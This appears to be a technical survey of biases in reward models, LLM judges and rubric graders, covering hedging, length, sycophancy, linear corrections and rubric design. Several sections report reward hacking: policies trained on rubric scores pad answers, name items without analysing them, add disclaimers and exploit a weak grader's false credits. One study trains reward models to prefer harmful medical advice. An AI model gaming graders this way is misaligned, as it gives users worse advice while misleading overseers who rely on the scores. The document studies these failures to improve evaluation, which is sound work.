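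People did not appear to share the bias. Nine annotators marked 100 question-answering examples, with a different group of three for each wording. Their accuracy was 87.3% for both confident and neutral wording and 87.0% for hedged wording. This makes an effect as large as Llama-3-8B's very unlikely in people. It is weaker evidence against a small effect, because the sample was small and because rejecting more answers lowers accuracy on correct answers but raises it on incorrect ones, and these changes can offset each other in the overall figure.

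### How reward models treat hedged answers

Whereas EMBER tests judges, *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests five trained reward models on four question sets: PlausibleQA, BigBench, MMLU and a multiple-choice version of the school mathematics set GSM8K. Three of the models are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and one is from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). The fifth, built on DeBERTa, is older and much weaker.

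Each answer appeared in a direct form, "The answer is" followed by the answer, and a hedged form, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" followed by the same answer. Writing C for correct, I for incorrect and U for expressed uncertainty, Fein and colleagues expect a good reward model to follow

$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

This ordering is a rubric in which a hedge cannot raise the score of a correct answer or lower the score of an incorrect one. Under a rubric that scores only the final answer, a hedge should not change the score at all, so C should score the same as C+U, and I the same as I+U.

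The table shows simple averages over the four collections, before and after a correction explained below.

| Reward model | Hedged correct beats direct incorrect, before → after | Hedged incorrect beats direct incorrect, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 46% → 72% | 5% → 60% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 53% → 74% | 13% → 64% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 28% → 60% | 5% → 60% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 52% → 75% | 26% → 70% |
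| DeBERTa | 40% → 49% | 34% → 46% |

Adding a hedge to the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average. The Llama-based Skywork model, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, lost 27.1 points and scored the direct wrong answer higher than the hedged correct one more than half the time.

Fein and colleagues conclude that all five models prefer unhedged incorrect answers to hedged ones. That holds on average, but the AllenAI model preferred the hedged version 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA and 5.6% of the time on GSM8K, so the preference depends on the questions as well as the model.

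The hedged form also has seven more words than the direct one, which is a lot in a one-sentence answer. Scoring a version that adds words without hedging, such as "Having read the question above, the answer is", would show how much of the drop comes from the extra words. I doubt they explain most of it, because confident markers had only a small effect in EMBER, but those results come from other models.

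*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that language models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged ones 40.2%. A reward model that can't detect whether an answer is right could therefore predict quality a little better by penalising hedges. The signal is weak, since 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge, and it disappears in a slice that adds the same hedge to correct and incorrect answers. Comparing existing hedged and unhedged answers is also a poor way to test hedging, because the two groups differ in accuracy.

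### Removing a bias with a linear correction

Fein and colleagues tried to remove the biases from inside each model. A reward model turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$, from which its last layer computes the score. They collected these lists for many hedged and direct versions of the same answers, averaged each group, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. If $\mathbf{p}$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, the corrected list is

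$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{null}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this removes the component of $\mathbf{h}$ along $\mathbf{p}$ and leaves the rest unchanged. The last layer then computes the score from $\mathbf{h}_{\text{null}}$, and the model needs no retraining.

The correction brought every model's average hedging penalty to between −3.6 and +1.8 points. Before the correction, the Llama-based Skywork model preferred the direct form of a correct answer about 98% of the time when it ranked the unhedged answers correctly and 94% when it didn't. Afterwards the figures were 65% and 39%. The model's response to a hedge therefore depended more on whether it ranked the unhedged answers correctly, a difference the bias had mostly hidden.

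Whether the corrected scores are right depends on the rubric. After the correction, four of the models give the higher score to a wrong answer with a hedge 60% to 70% of the time. Fein and colleagues want this result, but under a rubric that scores only correctness, it is a modest bias towards hedging.

Removing a direction can also destroy useful information. In another test, Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each answer and measured the correlation between the reward model's preferred label and the answer's correctness. The full correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the larger Qwen-based Skywork model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Llama-based one. At half strength, the Llama-based model's correlation stayed at 0.35.

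The same method worked for length in most models. Fein and colleagues compared a correct math answer with a wrong one of similar length, then had Llama-3.1-8B expand the correct answer from about 171 words to 477.

| Reward model | Short correct answer wins | Long correct answer wins | Long correct answer wins, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
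| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |

DeBERTa rewarded length so strongly that it appeared accurate when the correct answers were long, although its accuracy was near chance when they were short. The four newer models were less accurate on the long answers. Fein and colleagues think efforts to remove their length bias went too far, which may be part of the explanation. But the Llama-based Skywork model scores elaborate answers slightly higher on RM-BENCH, so the direction of the bias seems to depend on the task. The experiment also has no long wrong answers, so it can't show whether the models penalized length or flaws that Llama introduced when it expanded the answers.

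The corrections had little effect on accuracy elsewhere. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before and after the hedging correction, and 69.3% after the length correction. Fein and colleagues also reduced a bias towards answers in particular positions in a list, but only for some of the models.

### Agreement and familiar writing styles

The linear correction did not work for agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that a reward model answered correctly without a suggestion, then added a suggested answer to the user's message. A model that scored answers on correctness would favor the suggested answer whenever it was right and never when it was wrong.

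| Reward model | Sides with a correct user | Sides with an incorrect user |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 95.9% | 23.7% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 89.3% | 30.8% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 84.0% | 43.1% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 99.6% | 58.3% |
| DeBERTa | 60.2% | 63.3% |

The AllenAI model looks best if the user is always right and nearly worst if the user is always wrong, so the slice needs both kinds of cases. The Llama-based Skywork model rejected the correct answer 10.7% of the time after the user suggested it, even though it could already identify the correct answer to every one of these questions.

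Removing the direction for agreement lowered agreement with users who were wrong, but always had a harmful side effect, such as lowering agreement with users who were right. This makes sense if the model uses the same internal feature for both "matches what the user said" and "matches a claim that is probably true". A hedge is a fixed set of words, whereas agreement depends on how the answer relates to the prompt and on who is right.

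Fein and colleagues put the writing style of particular language models in the same resistant group. For 4,800 answers to real user prompts, they measured how likely each answer was under one language model compared with the median of nine others, then correlated this relative likelihood with the reward. The average correlation was about 0.1 in magnitude, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction.

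These correlations are weaker evidence than the other results because nobody rewrote the answers. Text that resembles a strong model's writing may also be better, so the correlations may partly reflect quality. A slice could test this by having two language models paraphrase the same answers and checking the facts in both versions.

### Assertiveness and sentiment in ordinary answers

Fein and colleagues' hedged answers are one sentence long, but most answers that reward models score in practice are longer. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested longer answers in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, covers twelve biases in both reward models and judges. They drew 500 pairs per bias from HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences between two answers.

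Gemini 2.0 Flash then rewrote both answers in each pair. For assertiveness, it made the rejected answer sound more certain and the chosen one less certain. In one sentiment pair, the correct answer begins "Regrettably" and the incorrect one begins "It is wonderful and exciting that". For authority, it added citations or other authoritative references to the rejected answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the rewritten answers again, and Zhou and colleagues kept only pairs in which it still agreed with the original human choice. That left 351 pairs for assertiveness, 397 for sentiment and 380 for authority.

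The table shows how many of a scorer's originally correct choices became incorrect after the rewrite.

| Scorer | Type | Assertiveness | Sentiment | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 6.3% | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Reward model | 7.0% | 6.5% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 20.7% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Reward model | 21.6% | 14.9% | 6.6% |
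| GRM-Llama3-8B | Reward model | 28.1% | 12.4% | 12.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General-purpose judge | 5.9% | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | General-purpose judge | 35.3% | 22.3% | 28.2% |
| Selene-1-Mini | Judge trained for evaluation | 43.8% | 20.6% | 21.6% |

Assertiveness hurt every scorer here more than sentiment did. Zhou and colleagues say the newer Skywork models are robust because their preference data is larger and cleaner, and the drop from 21.6% to 6.3% between two versions built on Llama-3.1-8B fits that explanation.

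The small effect for those models contrasts with Fein and colleagues' results, where a hedge in the correct answer lowered the same two models' accuracy by 23 and 27 points. The measures differ, but the length of the answers may explain much of the gap. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" makes up most of a one-line answer and casts doubt on all of it, while a few assertive words in a long answer leave plenty of other text to judge. An evaluator should therefore test with answers of the same length as those the reward model will score.

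Some of the changed choices are probably not due to bias. Rewriting both answers changes some close choices in either direction, but the published rate counts only changes from correct to incorrect. Across all nine biases that apply to reward models, the Llama-based Skywork-V2 model made 288 such changes and 243 in the opposite direction. Its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 81.5%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.056). For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118 across twelve biases, a gap that is hard to explain without bias.

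The length control is loose. Zhou and colleagues dropped pairs in which the original rejected answer was more than twice as long as the chosen one, so it can still be nearly twice as long, and they applied this filter before the rewriting. In all the rewritten pairs, surface form favours the wrong answer. As with fabricated citations, a scorer that simply penalised assertive or cheerful writing would pass.

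JudgeBiasBench also counts sycophancy as a superficial quality. In its example, the user believes that 0.11 is larger than 0.9, and the worse answer wrongly says "You are absolutely correct." A scorer that prefers this answer has made an arithmetic error, perhaps because of the agreement, so the result shouldn't count towards an average for tone.

### When the politer answer is also longer

Politeness is hard to vary alone, and Puri and Prakash's study shows what can follow. They were investigating what happens when someone trains a reward model to prefer harmful advice. As a harmless comparison, they trained the same reward model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, labelling the politer answer in each pair as the better one. Then they audited the pairs:

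| | Politer answers | Other answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 138.5 | 107.2 | 29% more |
| Hedge words | 6.05 | 4.43 | 37% more |
| Hedge words per 100 tokens | 4.4 | 4.1 | 6% more |
| Answers with an exclamation mark | 41% | 0% | |

I calculated the third row, which suggests that most of the extra hedges came with the extra length. Matching the number of tokens might have nearly fixed both the length and the number of hedges.

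The politer answers were often less specific too. In one pair about afternoon headaches, the plainer answer mentions caffeine withdrawal and eye strain as possible causes, and the politer one leaves them out.

Before this training, the reward model chose the politer answer in 40% of pairs, and Puri and Prakash describe it as nearly indifferent to politeness. That interpretation is doubtful because the audit found that the model's scores tended to rise with length, with a correlation of 0.34 on preference pairs. The politer answers may therefore have gained from their length and lost about as much from being vague or effusive.

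The training taught the model more than politeness. Afterwards, the correlation between its margins on a separate test and the difference in hedge words rose from 0.07 to 0.26. The harmful answers in that test contained more hedges than the sound ones, and the model now chose the harmful answer in 9.5% of pairs, up from none. Puri and Prakash suggest that the hedges may explain part of this increase. Their main finding still holds, because the models trained on harmful advice chose the harmful answer in 88% to 98% of the same pairs, but the comparison did not isolate the effect of politeness.

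Their harmful training sets were much better matched, with differences of 6% to 9% in tokens and under 3% in hedge words. They set the length and hedge density for each batch of answers regardless of which answer they would label as better. They also told the model writing the sound answers not to recommend a doctor by default, so that a referral wouldn't identify those answers. Both instructions would be easy to add to a prompt for generating polite answers.

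### Generic disclaimers

Few studies seem to test directly how generic disclaimers affect reward scores. Fein and colleagues tested a hedge that casts doubt on the answer itself, unlike a generic disclaimer such as "this is only general information", and JudgeBiasBench has no category for disclaimers.

The closest experiment to a disclaimer test is in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), which adds a fixed, harmless padding sentence to answers. The measured bias from this padding was 0.547 for the small judge Qwen3-1.7B and roughly 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax models. This suggests that empty text has little effect on strong judges, but the study tested judges, not reward models, and disclaimers may have associations that padding lacks, such as with refusals.

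Human ratings don't show what a reward model would learn from the preference labels either. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) tested whether people who say they value safety give more credit to refusals and AI disclaimers. The estimated coefficient was 0.40 with a standard error of 0.22, so the 95% interval, about −0.03 to 0.83, includes both no effect and a fairly large one. The measure also combines refusals with disclaimers, even though an answer with a disclaimer can be complete, unlike a refusal.

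To find out how a reward model treats disclaimers, an evaluator has to test it on a set of prompts chosen for that purpose. Some of those prompts should have rubrics that require a disclaimer, as in crisis support, because a reward model trained to ignore every disclaimer would pass the test on the ibuprofen question but fail it on these prompts.

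## Graders that score each rubric criterion

A reward model trained on preference labels outputs a single number, so if a disclaimer raises the score, the evaluator can't see why. A rubric grader scores each criterion, so the evaluator can trace a change in the score to particular criteria. The evaluator can also edit the rubric while keeping the answer the same.

### From verdicts to a score

HealthBench, the medical benchmark with rubrics from clinicians, divides the points an answer earns by the positive points available:

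$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the grader finds that the criterion describes the answer and 0 otherwise. Criteria for undesirable behaviour have negative weights, so they lower the numerator when they apply and are left out of the denominator. The benchmark averages the result over its prompts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with rubrics, uses the same fraction as a training reward and clips it to between 0 and 1, so a heavily penalised answer gets 0 instead of a negative score.

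Another version of the formula gives credit for avoiding each penalty and divides by all the points, positive and negative. Suppose the ibuprofen rubric, with its 5 positive points, also has a penalty of 2 for recommending a test that the reader doesn't need:

| Answer | HealthBench's formula | Credit for avoided penalties |
|---|---|---|
| BP (better, plain) | 5/5 = 1.00 | 7/7 = 1.00 |
| WP (worse, plain) | 3/5 = 0.60 | 5/7 = 0.71 |
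| BP with a needless test | 3/5 = 0.60 | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| Empty answer | 0/5 = 0.00 | 2/7 = 0.29 |

Scores can be compared only if they are calculated with the same formula. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model's HealthBench answers scored 0.212 with the original formula and 0.474 with an alternative.

With either formula, a disclaimer has no effect of its own. If $s_i'$ is the verdict after a surface rewrite, HealthBench's score changes by

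$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(s_i' - s_i)}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

which is zero unless at least one verdict flips. This might seem to make surface bias impossible, but there are two ways for surface form to get in. The grader can make a mistake, or the criterion can reward something close to surface form. If a rubric includes "mentions side effects", an answer that drops in those words has earned the points, however little it says about them.

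Many rubrics give most of their weight to criteria that ask for something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from the rubrics for 500 prompts. Presence criteria held 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that ask for something to be absent, such as errors or fabricated details, held 8.6%. In HealthBench the split was 76.1% to 22.5%. The distinction is not sharp, since one of the "presence" examples is "uses clear, jargon-free language", but counting every style criterion as an absence criterion would still leave presence with nearly 80% of the weight in the first set. Each extra sentence therefore gives a response another chance to earn points, and few criteria can take points away.

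### Recording which verdicts flip

To build a slice at the level of criteria, the evaluator grades an answer before and after a surface rewrite and records every verdict that changes. The rewrite has already passed its checks, so no verdict should change unless the criterion concerns the surface property itself. What a flip means depends on its direction and on what the criterion asks for:

| Verdict on the criterion | Criterion asks for presence | Criterion asks for absence |
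|---|---|---|
| From failed to passed | The grader credits words that don't supply the content | The grader overlooks a fault that is still there |
| From passed to failed | The grader misses content among the added text | The grader treats the added text as a fault |

The evaluator should sort criteria by whether they require something to be present or absent, not by the sign of their weight. "Contains no medically incorrect statements" has a positive weight but requires that something be absent. For criteria with negative weights, "passed" means that the behaviour didn't occur. It also helps to grade the unedited answer twice and compare how often verdicts change by chance with how often they change after the rewrite.

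One useful rewrite adds words from a criterion that the answer fails. WP tells the reader to read the leaflet, so it fails the pharmacist criterion. The evaluator can add either "Pharmacists stock both medicines." or "Wholesalers stock both medicines." The two sentences are the same length, and neither tells the reader to ask anyone for advice. If only the sentence about pharmacists flips the verdict, the grader is matching words, and the score rises from 0.6 to 1.0 even though the answer still fails the criterion.

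*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports something similar for one criterion, which requires an answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. The table shows how often the training grader failed each version of a medical answer.

| Version | Failed the criterion |
|---|---|
| Original answer | 54.0% |
| Paraphrase | 56.3% |
| Key sentence deleted | 57.1% |
| Mildly inappropriate recommendation inserted | 80.5% |
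| Terms from the rubric added | 81.7% |

The grader penalized added terms as much as inappropriate advice, and barely penalized the omission of the most important sentence. A second grader reviewed a sample of the fail verdicts on answers with only extra detail and found 67.3% of them unwarranted. However, these are overall rates, in which opposite changes cancel out, so the paraphrase could have flipped a fifth of the verdicts and still moved the total by only 2.3 points.

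### Naming an item without saying anything about it

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also measured how similar edits change the whole reward. The edits, made to an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, imitate what policies tend to do after training on rubric scores. The table gives the change in reward, in points out of 100, for the usual weighted sum and for a version that groups the same criteria and gives credit only when a whole group passes.

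| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| Name a concrete item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 |

The medical rubrics have roughly 30 criteria each. If the weights were equal, one criterion would be worth a little over 3 points, so naming an item flips about two verdicts on average. Deleting the key recommendation lowers the score by less than a third of one criterion, no more than paraphrasing changes it. Perhaps the advice often appeared elsewhere in the answer, or the answer had already failed the relevant criterion. Even so, the weighted sum fails here because it rewards empty mentions and barely changes when the main advice is removed.

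Grouping the criteria stops the reward from rising when a response names an item, but makes the reward no more sensitive to the missing recommendation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes also giving each group a condition that makes it fail, such as delaying urgent care. With those conditions, the needless test lowers the reward by 5.8 points and deleting the recommendation lowers it by 2.2.

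The +7.3 average doesn't show whether the grader was wrong, because it combines mistakes with cases where naming an item satisfies a criterion such as "mentions X". The other domains suggest that the wording of the criteria matters a lot. Naming an item raised the reward by 2.4 points in dialogue, and the changes in writing (+1.3) and science (−0.8) were too small to distinguish from zero. Science criteria typically require a derivation or a specific result, and 195 of 300 naming edits there left the reward unchanged, compared with 37 of 300 in medicine.

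### Keeping the answer and changing the rubric

When Bagaria and colleagues reversed a criterion and kept the answer fixed, most verdicts failed to flip. A fuller test also rewords the criterion, which should leave the verdict alone:

| Criterion shown to the grader | BP | WP |
|---|---|---|
| "Tells the reader to ask a pharmacist or doctor before taking ibuprofen" | Met | Not met |
| "Advises checking with a doctor or pharmacist before using ibuprofen" | Met | Not met |
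| "Does not tell the reader to ask a pharmacist or doctor before taking ibuprofen" | Not met | Met |

If the criterion keeps its 2 points, the reversal should swap the two scores, giving BP 0.6 and WP 1.0.

The reversed criterion has to be an exact negation of the original. "Says there is no need to ask a pharmacist" only sounds like the opposite. Neither answer says that, so the correct verdict on WP would be "not met" for both the original criterion and this one. Rewording the criterion can't replace reversing it, since a grader that accepts any answer on the right topic would pass the rewording test.

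*Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment on a judge that reads a rubric and chooses between two answers. The judge reasons in a short sequence of vectors instead of written text, which makes it faster. For each of 398 pairs from RewardBench, GLM-5.2 paraphrased one criterion and also wrote a version of it changed to favour a designated answer. A separate call to GLM-5.2 checked that the paraphrase kept the meaning and that the other edit changed nothing else.

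Changing the criterion shifted the log-odds of the designated answer by 4.58 on average. A shift of that size multiplies the odds by about 98, enough to turn an even choice into a 99% preference. The paraphrase had a much smaller effect. Yuan and colleagues then showed the judge the original rubric but supplied the vectors it had produced under the changed one. The log-odds still shifted by 2.75, so the judge's intermediate reasoning accounted for much of the change.

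This is convincing evidence that the judge uses the criterion, but weaker evidence that wording doesn't matter. The results are averages of signed shifts, so if a paraphrase moved individual preferences in both directions, the shifts could cancel out. The share of pairs in which the paraphrase reversed the preference would settle whether wording matters.

An evaluator can combine the rubric edits with the four-cell design by reversing the criterion for both BP and BE. A grader that responds correctly only for the plain answer has the same weakness as Model D, which followed the rubric in only one format.

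### Should a grader follow a bad rubric?

In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) changed the whole rubric instead of one criterion. They trained two judges to compare answers and tested them on RM-Bench's Hard pairs, where the worse answer has the more elaborate form. The original model behind the judge wrote five rubrics for each pair, and GPT-5 rated them on how well they captured the prompt's intent and distinguished the better answer from the worse one. The table covers 300 pairs that had at least one good and one bad rubric.

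| Judge built on | No rubric | Random rubric | Good rubric | Bad rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B-SFT | 50.3% | 48.3% | 58.5% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0% | 62.4% | 74.7% | 49.3% |

Random rubrics had little net effect because good and bad rubrics had large effects that roughly cancelled, not because the judges ignored them. GPT-5 rated a rubric partly on whether it separated the two answers correctly, so some of the gain from good rubrics may come from selecting those that point to the known winner. Using only Hard pairs also makes the gain harder to interpret, since a rubric that rewarded brevity would look good on them.

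Kawabata and Sugawara treat the losses that bad rubrics cause as a failure, and train a judge to label each rubric helpful or misleading and to decide without the rubric when it seems misleading. Across all of RM-Bench, this raised the Qwen-based judge's accuracy from 81.3% to 87.8%.

Whether that is an improvement depends on the purpose. It makes sense for a developer who has machine-written rubrics of uncertain quality and wants accurate preferences. But such a judge might also reject a deliberately reversed criterion, and would then fail the rubric-change test because it was working as intended. If an organisation has written unusual requirements on purpose, a grader that overrides them is no longer measuring whether responses meet the rubric. The drop to 49.3% is therefore partly a good result in a test of rubric-following.

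### Credit that the answer hasn't earned

Mahmoud and colleagues studied the grader's mistakes while a policy was training on its grades. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts, with rewards from either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. At regular checkpoints, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same rubrics. The researchers counted a criterion as wrongly credited if the training grader passed it and all three other models failed it.

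The weaker grader gave about seven times as many wrong credits. The ratio was only two to four before training. On the original model's answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed 10.3% of criteria in medicine and 19.8% in science, against 4.8% and 5.5% for GPT-OSS-120B. The comparison is rough because the earlier figures use the panel's majority verdict instead of a unanimous one, but the increase fits the idea that training steers a policy towards answers its grader misjudges.

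The trend during training is consistent with this. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of the weight of criteria newly credited since the previous checkpoint was credited wrongly. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

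Some of the credits counted as wrong for the stronger grader may be the panel's mistakes. On a separate set of answers with labels from human experts, GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as the panel members, with scores of about 80 on a measure that weights passes and fails equally. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The experts' labels support the ranking of the two graders better than the exact ratio.

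A language model sorted 53,447 wrong credits into six types. The examples below are invented.

| Type of mistake | Share | Criterion | What the answer says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts one part of a compound criterion | 32.9% | Advises against regular ibuprofen and explains why | Gives the advice without a reason |
| Accepts too few items | 3.1% | Names three painkillers to avoid | Names two |
| Infers content that isn't there | 17.9% | Tells the reader to ask a pharmacist | "Read the leaflet", which may give that advice |
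| Overlooks a missing reason, contrast or qualifier | 16.6% | Says paracetamol is generally safer | "Paracetamol is always safer" |
| Accepts a related idea | 8.3% | Tells the reader to ask a pharmacist | "Ask a friend who takes lisinopril" |
| Matches only the topic | 21.1% | Tells the reader to ask a pharmacist | "Pharmacists stock both medicines" |

The mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both graders, in both domains and throughout training. This is useful for designing the worse answers in a slice. Many graders will notice that an answer never mentions pharmacists, so an evaluator learns more from near misses like those in the last column. Splitting each compound criterion into separate ones could be an easy improvement to the rubric. It would prevent the most common mistake in the table, but it would also increase the number of criteria on which an answer can earn points.

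### Longer answers under a better grader

A more accurate grader doesn't fix a rubric that mostly rewards presence. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The three panel members' verdicts, averaged, show where the extra text earned points:

| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
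| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A safety disclaimer or referral | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| A style or manner | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| No errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Nothing forbidden | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

Disclaimers and referrals improved most, presumably because a model can add the same sentence to almost any medical answer. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different checkpoints and found a correlation of 0.53 between length and the share of presence criteria met. For absence criteria, the correlation was zero.

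The panel also compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, once with the rubric and once without it. On 304 of the 432 prompts where neither comparison was a tie, the panel preferred the trained model's answer when it used the rubric and the original model's answer when it didn't.

The judges who rated answers without the rubric still had instructions, which asked them to rate conciseness and relevance and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. The instructions also based the factual correctness rating on the number of errors, with the lowest rating for five or more. Longer answers contain more claims and so more wrong ones, even if the share of wrong claims stays the same. That share had almost no correlation with how many presence criteria an answer met (−0.008). The fall in the factual rating, from 4.85 to 4.00 out of 7, may therefore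 reflect length more than a higher error rate. A reader of medical advice could still reasonably prefer fewer errors in total.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same conflict between two sets of HealthBench criteria. A policy built on Qwen3-4B trained on a weighted sum of medical criteria. Coverage is its score on the benchmark's detailed criteria for each prompt. The other measure uses a smaller set of consensus criteria from physicians, which ask, for instance, whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Two graders scored both:

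| Grader | Coverage, before → after training | Physician criteria, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.6 → 32.1 | 54.1 → 26.0 |
| Doubao-lite | 38.1 → 55.8 | 78.0 → 69.8 |

Both graders agree on the direction of the change but differ greatly on its size. Doubao-lite belongs to the same family as the grader that supplied the training reward, so it may share the mistakes that the policy learned to exploit. Before training, Doubao-lite passed 27.5% of all positive physician criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed, with all positive criteria as the denominator. After training, that share was 44% to 46%. Using a grader from the training family would have made the harm look small.

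DeepSeek-V4-Pro is also an imperfect substitute for a physician when grading. Its agreement with physicians' labels on these criteria was 0.62, close to the average physician's 0.65, but on complex responses it was only 0.45, compared with 0.57 for the average physician. With a third grader, GPT-5.6-luna, scores on the physician criteria also fell sharply, from 33.7 to 14.4.

Length may explain part of this. The trained policy's answers averaged 11,700 characters, up from 3,000. In response to "My baby has a fever", it wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in verbose text. Halving the token limit during training cut the average to 6,800 characters but raised the physician score only from 26.0 to 27.1. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* concludes that length is not the cause, which goes a little too far because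 the shortened answers were still more than twice the original length.

The comparison with grouped criteria is stronger evidence that something else matters. Training on the same criteria, but with credit only for complete groups, gave a physician score of 34.9 with answers of 10,400 characters. Those answers were much longer than those from the limited run and still scored higher. How a grader combines its verdicts can evidently change what a policy learns, even when the criteria stay the same.

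### Adjusting a rubric score for length

Some developers now correct for length after grading. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cites OpenAI's HealthBench Professional benchmark and GPT-5.5 system card as examples of evaluations that penalise longer answers. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a broadly similar adjustment for a Chinese medical benchmark. The score is the share of rubric points earned, and any answer that contains a critical safety error gets no points.

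To estimate the effect of length, Zhao and colleagues asked two models for concise, default and detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. The median length rose from about 500 to 1,900 characters for one model and from about 800 to 2,500 for the other, and the scores rose too. They fitted a slope for each model on each of two types of scenario and averaged the four, which gave 0.058 of the total score per 1,000 characters. In its simplest form, the adjustment is then

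$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{raw score} - 0.0000575 \times (L - L_{\text{ref}})$$

where $L$ is the average length of a model's answers and $L_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference length for that type of scenario. The table shows four of the ten models on the scenarios that state the clinical question outright.

| Model | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M4 | 0.658 | 0.658 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 0.453 | 0.407 |
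| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.448 | 0.426 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.442 | 0.456 |

By this formula, Doubao-Seed's answers were about 800 characters over the reference length and Kimi's were about 240 under it. That difference moved Kimi from fourth place to second. The ranking of the ten models didn't change on the harder scenarios, which give a full laboratory report and leave the model to find the problem.

Like other length corrections, this one can't separate length from content, because a model asked for detail also includes more of what the rubric rewards. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the slope combines the two. The slope also comes from only two models, and another model may use its extra words better or worse. It doesn't transfer to English either, because 1,000 Chinese characters hold much more text than 1,000 English characters.

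Padding can separate length from completeness for these graders, as it did for ordinary reward scores. An evaluator can lengthen the concise answers with sentences that satisfy no criterion, then fit a new slope of score against length. If the rubric has no criterion on length and the grader follows it, the new slope should be zero. A positive slope would mean the grader gave credit for criteria the padded answers don't meet, and the evaluator could use the verdicts that changed to find which criteria to rewrite. If the rubric's writers want shorter answers, they can add a criterion for concision and decide how many points it is worth.

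## What a fixed set of slices misses: unlisted properties and optimisation

Each slice so far began with a property somebody thought to test, such as length or a disclaimer. A reward model may also favour a property nobody listed. And when a developer trains a policy on the scores, the policy may start writing answers quite unlike those in the slice.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives the clearest example of an unlisted property. It explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins so often in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. The check covered "goblin" and "gremlin" only because a safety researcher had noticed a few uses of the words and asked to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch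 and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

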